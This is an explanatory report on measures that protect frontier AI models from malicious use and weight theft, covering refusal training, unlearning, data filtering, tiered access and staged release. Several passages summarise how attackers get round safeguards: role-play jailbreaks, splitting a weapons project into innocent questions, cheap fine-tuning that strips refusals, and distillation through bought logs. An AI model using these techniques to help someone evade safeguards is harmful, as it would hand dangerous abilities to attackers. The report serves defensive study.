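# Measures against malicious use and theft of frontier AI models

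## The two threats and the kinds of measure against them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies that develop these models defend them against two threats, malicious use and theft. Some people want to use a model to do serious harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Others want to steal the model so that they can run it on their own computers and set their own rules for its use.

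*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. This excludes accidents, as well as misalignment, in which the model itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Model theft means obtaining a model, or a working copy of its abilities, without permission. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, by Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), draws a similar distinction between attacks on AI models and attacks that use AI models against the rest of the world. Theft and misuse are often part of the same plan, since a stolen model is an unusually good tool for misuse, but a rival company may steal a model only to save the cost of developing one.

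### Weights, served models and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a frontier model has billions of weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the network does well. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

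The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Initial training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are worth stealing because copying them costs almost nothing by comparison.

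A model gets its broad knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This shapes how it answers, including which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training, and anyone who has the weights can use it to remove the refusals.

Most users never have access to the weights. The developer keeps them on servers it controls and lets people send requests through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). The developer can inspect a request, withhold the answer, close the account or replace the model with a corrected one overnight. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts a chat interface, content processing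 and other software around several models. Many safeguards are part of the system rather than the weights.

Developers give users different degrees of access to their models. Some offer a model only inside their own app, others offer it through an API, and some also let customers fine-tune it through the API without giving them the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies "control the interaction you have with the helper", while an open-weight model is a helper that "you just get to take home".

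### Three routes to a dangerous ability

If a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) could give real help with a weapon, someone could try to get that help by using the model through the developer's service, stealing its weights, or training a copy on its answers.

Using the served model requires the fewest resources. The attacker can ask for harmful help directly. If that fails, he can try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or filtered to withhold, or he can split a harmful project into many questions that each look innocent. Where the developer sells fine-tuning, he can submit training data that makes the model less likely to refuse. Shah and colleagues treat the fine-tuning interface as a separate attack surface, but it belongs with ordinary use here because the developer still sees the inputs and can reject them.

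To steal a model's weights, a thief must break into the systems that hold them or find an insider who will smuggle them out. The thief then has an exact copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

An attacker can copy a model without breaking in, by sending it a great many prompts and training his own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers use it legitimately on their own models. The copy is approximate, and it may lack the abilities that a weapon-maker wants because, as Shah and colleagues note, refusals could keep the dangerous answers out of the collected data. Closing the attacker's accounts does not reliably stop the practice. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign actors who buy logs of conversations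 that other people held through legitimate accounts.

People can also get around all of these measures by downloading an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. According to CBS News, the Chinese developer Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in some categories. Measures to protect a closed model therefore protect, at most, the abilities that no open model has yet. This lead lasts months, but that may matter a good deal if people use the time to prepare other defenses.

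### Six categories of measure

Researchers in the field don't expect any single measure to be enough. Ee and colleagues borrowed their guiding principle from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a defense should have several layers and never depend entirely on one, however strong it looks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, sorts measures against malicious use into five categories. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model, for example by removing weapons-related documents from the training data. Behavioral alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to decline harmful requests. Detection and intervention covers checking requests and answers for signs of abuse and responding to it, which can mean blocking an answer, having a person review the case or,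 in severe cases, reporting it to the police. Access control determines who may use which abilities, through identity checks, access tiers and staged releases, and what the model may do on a computer. Supporting ecosystem measures help governments and other organizations withstand attacks aided by a model.

The Forum covers only measures on the model and the system around it, and deliberately excludes organizational security. That is tolerable for misuse alone, but it omits the main defense against theft, so the list needs weight security as a sixth category. This includes giving as few people as possible access to the weights, hardening the servers, watching for attempts to move the weights out, and keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs.

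Google DeepMind sorts much the same measures into four groups: training, deployment, security and societal readiness. The Forum's capability limitation and behavioral alignment both fall under training, while detection and access control fall under deployment. Shah and colleagues give weight security the same standing as the other groups, and they also discuss copying through the API under security, as a slow way of losing the model. Their societal readiness is narrower than the Forum's last category, because it means using AI systems to strengthen society's defenses, whereas the Forum also includes sharing threat information and reporting incidents. They add evaluations of dangerous capabilities, to show whether a model needs the measures, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to show whether the measures are good enough.

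Only DeepMind's arrangement separates the measures that protect the served model from those that protect the weights. Only the Forum's separates a model that is unable to help with misuse from one that refuses to, a difference that matters once the weights are stolen. The table lists the six categories against the three routes.

| Category | Use of the served model | Theft of the weights | Copying through answers | Still works after a theft? |
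|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Leaves the model less able to help | No barrier, but a less dangerous prize | Leaves less to copy | Partly, until the thief adds the missing knowledge |
| Behavioral alignment | The model declines | No barrier | May keep dangerous answers out of the copy | Barely: fine-tuning removes it |
| Detection and intervention | Blocks answers and exposes abusers | No barrier | Can expose mass collection of answers | No |
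| Access control | Keeps risky abilities from unvetted users | No barrier | Hinders mass accounts, but not the purchase of logs | No |
| Weight security | No effect | The main defense | Little effect | No: it has already failed |
| Supporting ecosystem measures | Make the harm harder to carry out | Make the harm harder to carry out | Make the harm harder to carry out | Yes |

The "partly" in the first row depends on who steals the model. The Forum warns that anyone can get around capability limits by putting the missing knowledge into the prompt or fine-tuning data. A state laboratory already has that knowledge, but an amateur who hoped to get it from the model would first have to find it elsewhere.

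### What a theft takes away

An invented example shows how the layers of defense work in sequence. A man with some college biology wants to grow a dangerous pathogen, and he uses his account with a chatbot that runs on a frontier model to ask for a protocol. The model refuses because its developer trained it to. He then finds a jailbreak, a role-play prompt in which the protocol belongs to a character in a story, and the model begins to write. A classifier, a separate model that scores text for harmfulness, flags the answer, and the system cuts it off halfway.

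So he splits the project into questions that could pass for coursework and spreads them over several weeks. Some of the answers are useful. But the developer keeps records, and an analyst connects the questions, closes the account and informs the authorities. When he signs up again under another name, he finds that the developer gives detailed help with pathogens only to researchers who can prove who they are.

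In September 2026 it became public that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News points out that the discovery was possible partly because Claude is a closed model whose use Anthropic monitors.

A malicious user who has the weights, and hardware that can run them, can use the model without an identity check, a classifier or analyst reviewing the requests, or an account that the developer could close. The model's refusals remain, because fine-tuning built them into the weights, but training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo them, according to research that the Frontier Model Forum cites. The user can also keep trying different phrasings without anyone noticing. The developer cannot fix the copy or recall it. Bengio and colleagues compare stolen weights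 to an open-weight release of the most capable models, possibly without the precautions that a developer takes before such a release, and in the hands of someone whom reputation, law and commerce do not restrain.

Theft weighs heavily in the planning because it undermines layered defenses. Layers are worth stacking when they fail for different reasons, so that an attacker who beats one still has to beat the next. Stealing the model defeats the classifiers, account checks and bans all at once, however good each of them was, and the thief can then take their time removing the model's refusals.

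The last step of the story is the least realistic for a lone amateur, because breaking into a frontier developer takes skill and money, and a person with both has less need of a chatbot's help with biology. More plausibly, a capable group steals the weights for its own purposes, and the weights later leak or change hands. Such groups may well exist. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a Greek outlet's account of a Financial Times report, describes security assessments in which OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

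### Defenses outside the model

An unrestricted model gives the man only instructions. He still needs materials, and supporting ecosystem measures can make these harder to get. One way to obtain a pathogen's genetic material is to order it from a company that synthesizes DNA. Shah and colleagues report that most of the leading companies compare each order with lists of prohibited pathogen sequences. The software also flags near matches, which staff review. US guidance recommends that the companies verify that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. These checks apply whether the instructions came from a served model, a stolen one or a library, but an attacker will look for a company that does not screen.

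If an attacker still manages to start an outbreak, the next defense is to detect it early. Laboratories can sequence genetic material in a city's wastewater and look for fragments whose quantity grows almost exponentially, as it would if an infection were spreading. The next defenses are contact tracing, quarantine, and stockpiles of vaccines and equipment.

Patching is the cybersecurity equivalent of screening, since an attacker cannot exploit a flaw that has already been repaired. AI systems can speed up patching. Google reported that Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws, directly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The US defense research agency DARPA funds work on translating old programs from the language C into Rust to eliminate a whole class of memory errors. To limit the damage from attacks that get through, operators can divide their networks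 so that an infection stays in one part, and keep backups offline.

Warning systems connect these efforts to the developers, who may be the first to see a new kind of abuse. The Forum recommends that developers report novel threats to the authorities, give outside researchers a clear channel for reporting problems, and decide in advance what would make them alert a government agency. It is difficult to make a warning specific enough to act on without also showing other attackers what to do.

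It is hard to say how much protection these measures give. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI-enabled harm, although some, such as procedures for responding to a cyberattack, are fairly mature. Funding is another weakness, because developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their models might do and so have limited reason to pay for society's defenses. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI is only one of the causes this money is meant for.

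Some of the tools also help both defenders and attackers. Either can use a program that finds software flaws, and the advantage goes to whoever acts first. Defenders may be worse off in biology, where one study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI could increase it.

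## Limiting what the model knows and will do

Developers build two of the six kinds of measure into the model's weights: behavioral alignment, mainly through refusal training, and capability limitation. Someone who steals the weights gets both, but the protection they offer after theft differs greatly, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, while filtering the training data may prevent the model from ever acquiring it.

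### How a model learns to refuse

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given, including a question about explosives. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, usually by combining three methods that the Frontier Model Forum describes. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example conversations. Some examples show it refusing a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Others show a helpful answer to a harmless question, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question, and the training rewards the model for the sort of answer they preferred. In the third method, an AI system does much of the judging by grading answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

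This training can teach a model to decline a chemistry question without making it forget any chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain largely unchanged. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

Refusals work well enough against someone who asks once and gives up. Developers can patch the jailbreaks that more determined users find, but only while they run the model themselves.

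### The price of removing refusals

The early measurements come from Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the chat version with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. Another team did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and a third removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

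Later results are no more encouraging. Researchers have since designed safeguards to resist tampering, but O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples.) *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for an ordinary purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

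A thief who can run a frontier model can certainly afford this, so the interesting question is whether developers can remove the knowledge underneath.

### Unlearning

One way to limit what a model knows is unlearning, which trains unwanted knowledge out of a finished model. The method researchers most often use for comparison, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. It trains the model so that text on the unwanted topic produces scrambled activations while other text produces the usual ones. A related method, circuit breaking, reroutes the activations that harmful text would normally produce.

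These methods work well under ordinary questioning. On one multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models revealed less of this knowledge than their filtered ones. But the knowledge returns quickly when a model is fine-tuned, which suggests that the methods had mostly disconnected it rather than removed it. The same researchers found that even fine-tuning on general text from Wikipedia soon made circuit-breaking ineffective. The Forum adds that a model may infer the lost knowledge from related knowledge it kept.

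### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data from the start. In the best-known test of this idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only which documents they left out.

The filter had two stages. The researchers used a language model to extract a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, which decided whether to drop it. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computing power as training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two of the terms,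 about 8% of the main training documents.

The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. In the most demanding format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored at chance. The models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

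The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking failed even with the abstract. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were harder to attack than models with only one, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

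The importance of the open-book result is debatable. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a layperson who had the abstract, and someone who already has the relevant text gains little from a model that repeats it. A model that could turn fifty papers into a working plan would be far more worrying, but multiple-choice questions don't test for that. Frontier models are much larger than the models tested and often have search tools, so the missing facts may be easy to supply.

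Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Teams that removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If they are right, detailed knowledge of pathogens is a good target. Hacking is probably a worse one, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which developers want to keep.

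### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not a lot. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about $50 of chip time. That is less than the cost for Llama 2, though the model attacked was a tenth of the size.

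The main difference between undoing a refusal and undoing a filter is the amount of data required. A hundred examples can be enough to undo a refusal, because the model already contains the relevant knowledge. To undo a filter, an attacker needs a large body of specialist text on the subject that the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining this text to be the bottleneck, and note that the datasets and tests behind their experiment cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute, at least for an amateur.

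Filtering data out of a model's training set is no longer an obstacle when that data is public. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than text and can predict, for example, how a mutation changes a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

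The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models, and left performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing families, whose sequences are mostly in the public domain, then reversed almost all of the loss for under $80, even in the largest model. The researchers measured prediction scores, which nobody can yet convert into a risk of harm.

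Filtered knowledge was harder to recover in larger models, so filtering may hold up better at the frontier. The results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) look even more promising. Using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens from otherwise harmless documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one thirtieth of the computing power.

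The 7,000 figure measures how much filtering weakens the model before anyone tampers with it. An attacker needs much less effort than that to restore the lost knowledge. Rathi and Radford's attack needed 13 times as many tokens against the token-filtered model as against one treated with RMU. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give absolute amounts in *DETER*. They also tried a stronger measure, suppression during pre-training. After every 50 normal training steps on filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents that the filter had removed, so that the model got worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

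| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pre-training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger model size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, from 0.10 million tokens (about one novel) to 2.09 million (about twenty novels), while unlearning after filtering increased it by less than half. Even the higher figure is a small amount of text. Small models have little medical knowledge without any filtering, so an attacker needs to restore only a little to match an unfiltered one.

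These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the gap may come from what was measured, since predicting medical text differs from answering hard questions about it. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that the field has too few reproducible evaluations because each team picks its own attacks and measures. It offers a common test that covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Findings also conflict on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse for proteins.

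### The dual-use objection

The strongest reason not to filter is that knowledge of how pathogens work also helps people develop vaccines, and knowledge of how intruders break into networks helps people defend them. The Forum warns that removing all such material would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. It adds that a model might still piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources, in which case filtering would have made the model less useful without making it safer.

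The experiments support part of this. Glarou and Jaggi tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. In their largest models, every method worsened performance on biology questions at least three times as much as on general subjects. The loss in biology was smaller than in medicine, but it affected the neighboring field, where the legitimate researchers work.

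Rathi and Radford showed that a more precise filter, which removes tokens instead of whole documents, preserves more of a model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. They also tested whether filtering interferes with refusals, since a model may need to understand a subject to decline questions about it. After refusal training, their model with medical tokens removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model could hardly distinguish medical questions from others.

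Developers can also give vetted users a different model from everyone else. Training a separate frontier model for each group would cost far too much, so *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents a way to get several models from one training run. The method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the network only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and on for a vaccine laboratory.

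In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and it cost a fifth as much when five versions were needed. With a module off, the model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, although the test limited the attacker to about half a million tokens. The method protects less against theft, because the developer's servers must hold the sensitive modules for authorized users. A thief who copies the complete network gets those modules too, unless the developer stores and guards them separately.

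O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler option that makes use of a weakness of filtering. If a filtered model can use facts that it finds in its prompt, a provider could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the knowledge in the model. Its method tags hazardous sentences with a special marker during further pre-training, then teaches the model to answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. This may spare legitimate science, but it has the same basic flaw as refusal training as a protection against theft, because the weights still contain the knowledge.

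### What open-weight release leaves

Developers of closed models can treat these methods as a supplement. According to the Forum, they rely more heavily on measures applied after deployment, which they find easier to implement and assess. A developer who publishes the weights gives up those later measures. Toh and Jain note that once someone downloads a copy, monitoring, rate limits, revocation and safeguard updates no longer apply to it.

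A license can forbid harmful uses of a published model, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose terms prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Defenses outside the model still work after publication, as they do after a theft. Of the measures applied to the model itself, only those built into the weights before release remain, and refusals are the easiest of these to remove. The developer is therefore left with limiting the model's capabilities and deciding whether to publish it at all.

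Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and examine it independently. But people can also modify the model, so a safety test of the original is weak evidence of how safe the modified versions are. Toh and Jain therefore argue that the test that matters before an open release is whether the safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

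## Controlling who may use which capabilities

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and decide who may use that knowledge. To do so, the developer must verify each user's identity, judge whether they have a legitimate need, assign them a level of access (a tier), enforce its limits on every request, and withdraw access if they abuse it.

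Identity matters because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether an answer would do harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. A system that relies only on the text has to answer both or refuse both. It can ask what the information is for, but an attacker will claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul therefore wants evidence that a user can't make up in the chat, such as an identity check or a government certificate.

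### One question, three users

In Wybitul's scheme, the developer and experts in the field first sort sensitive topics into categories by subject and risk, then decide which credential each category requires. In the example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low risk and requires nothing. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, are moderate risk and require proof of identity. Viral surface proteins are high risk and require biosafety certification, such as a government's approval to handle dangerous pathogens. The system then treats each request as follows:

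1. The model starts to write an answer.
2. A classifier sorts the answer into a category.
3. The system looks up the credential for that category and checks whether the user's account has it.
4. If it does, the user gets the answer. If it doesn't, and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and names the missing credential. If the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model finish but keep a fuller record and review the answer before releasing it.

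Suppose three users ask the question about surface proteins. The anonymous user gets a refusal and a message about biosafety certification. The student has verified her identity with a passport, which would be enough for a CRISPR protocol, but she gets the same refusal. The laboratory has the certification on file and gets the answer.

The student is the hard case because she may need the answer for a course. In an earlier version of the paper, Wybitul used only two categories and suggested that a recognized research institution could vouch for the user, which might have given the student access. The later version would stop more attackers but also more students.

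The scheme targets people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. If the system refuses the sensitive pieces by default, the attacker needs a credential, not just clever wording. This only works if some of the pieces fall into restricted categories, but Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into pieces that are all essential to harmless work.

The inconvenience looks small on average. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user, and that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. However, it would affect nearly all of a virologist's queries.

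Wybitul also argues that a developer can start without any loss by offering verification only for requests it already refuses. Legitimate users would gain an option and lose nothing, but the effect on safety is less clear, because anyone with a convincing credential could get answers that nobody could get before. Wybitul replies that the developer can make the requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. Wybitul did not test the proposal experimentally, and as of 2025 nobody had tested whether a classifier could reliably sort answers into such risk categories.

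### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also vary access over time. The Frontier Model Forum describes staged release as starting with a small group of outside users under strict monitoring, then adding verified commercial customers, then researchers, and finally the public. Developers can then see how people use and abuse the model before giving more of them access.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own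 code and open-source code, and to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

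A week later Anthropic released one new model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older and less capable model answers instead, and the user is told. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a program that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber safeguards, for a small number of life scientists. Users vetted for one field therefore don't gain access in the other. Anthropic keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. A US government order temporarily interrupted access to both models.

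The weak point of a staged release is the decision to move to the next stage. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. On June 9 it judged its safeguards ready. These statements may be compatible, because Anthropic had first called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, then released Fable 5 with deliberately imprecise ones that diverted most questions about biology. But Anthropic made the decision itself and had a commercial reason to make it soon.

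A developer that serves the model itself can return to an earlier, more restricted stage of release. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers for open-weight models, with more open release as the evidence of safety improves, but a developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

OpenAI took a similar course with a trusted access program, which gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, OpenAI limited one model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes leading labs converging on selective access as a way to sell their most cyber-capable models while controlling who uses them.

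### Vetting and tiers in practice

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program for security professionals that it had started slightly later. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers above ordinary access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the safeguards with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, attempting each one five times.

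| Access | Who can apply | Main work it permits | Users | Result in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No application needed | Reviewing and patching code, finding flaws in one's own source code | Anyone | Safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt |
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Safeguards intervened in 46; the other 4 succeeded |
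| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | No intervention; 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | Organizations, reviewed together with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Up to 25 | See below |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, and treats this as the figure for Specialized Access. The Red Team result was nearly the same, at 34 out of 50, or 68%. The safeguards therefore hardly restrict this kind of work at the second tier, where protection depends on choosing the right people and monitoring what they do. The system still blocks Red Team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, and Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service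 attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program's admission process. The first part resembles banks' know-your-customer checks. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations give their legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants for the Red Team tier must also show that they do this work, because identity alone is little evidence of need. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. A small firm that has neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each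 test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

The lowest tier is much quicker to enter, as Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within days. One security researcher writes in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked his work in the morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon, before the merger with Glasswing. Such fast approval is convenient for defenders but leaves little time to check applicants.

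After a company is approved, an administrator must assign the tier to particular roles or workspaces. If a company using the API exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, all of its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic needs records to see such activity, so the program requires participants to let it retain their data. The exception is organizations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention, which can also use the program without it. For them, Anthropic has to rely on real-time blocks, and there were none in the Red Team trials. A planned alternative will let eligible companies keep the records in cloud storage that they control.

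### What defenders did with the access

By May 22, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

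Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

The October figures are larger but less reliable. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic added 5,500 from open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical. The count rests on only 33 reports, from organizations that sorted their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher.

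Far fewer flaws have been fixed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, or about one for every fourteen vulnerabilities. In May, open-source developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them. That was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it is made public, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

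Restricted access mainly gives defenders time to patch flaws before attackers get similarly capable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Attackers could then use those models to exploit known flaws that defenders haven't patched. The results don't measure how many attackers the restrictions kept out, and there was no comparison group of similar organizations using public models. Anthropic notes that public models can already find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

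### How restricted access leaks

All these checks attach to an account rather than to the person using it, so a thief who steals a vetted researcher's login also gets the researcher's tier. Much of Anthropic's rulebook is therefore ordinary account security. Users need a second proof of identity to log in, and organizations must replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, even the Defense tier will stop accepting these keys and will require a login method that resists phishing.

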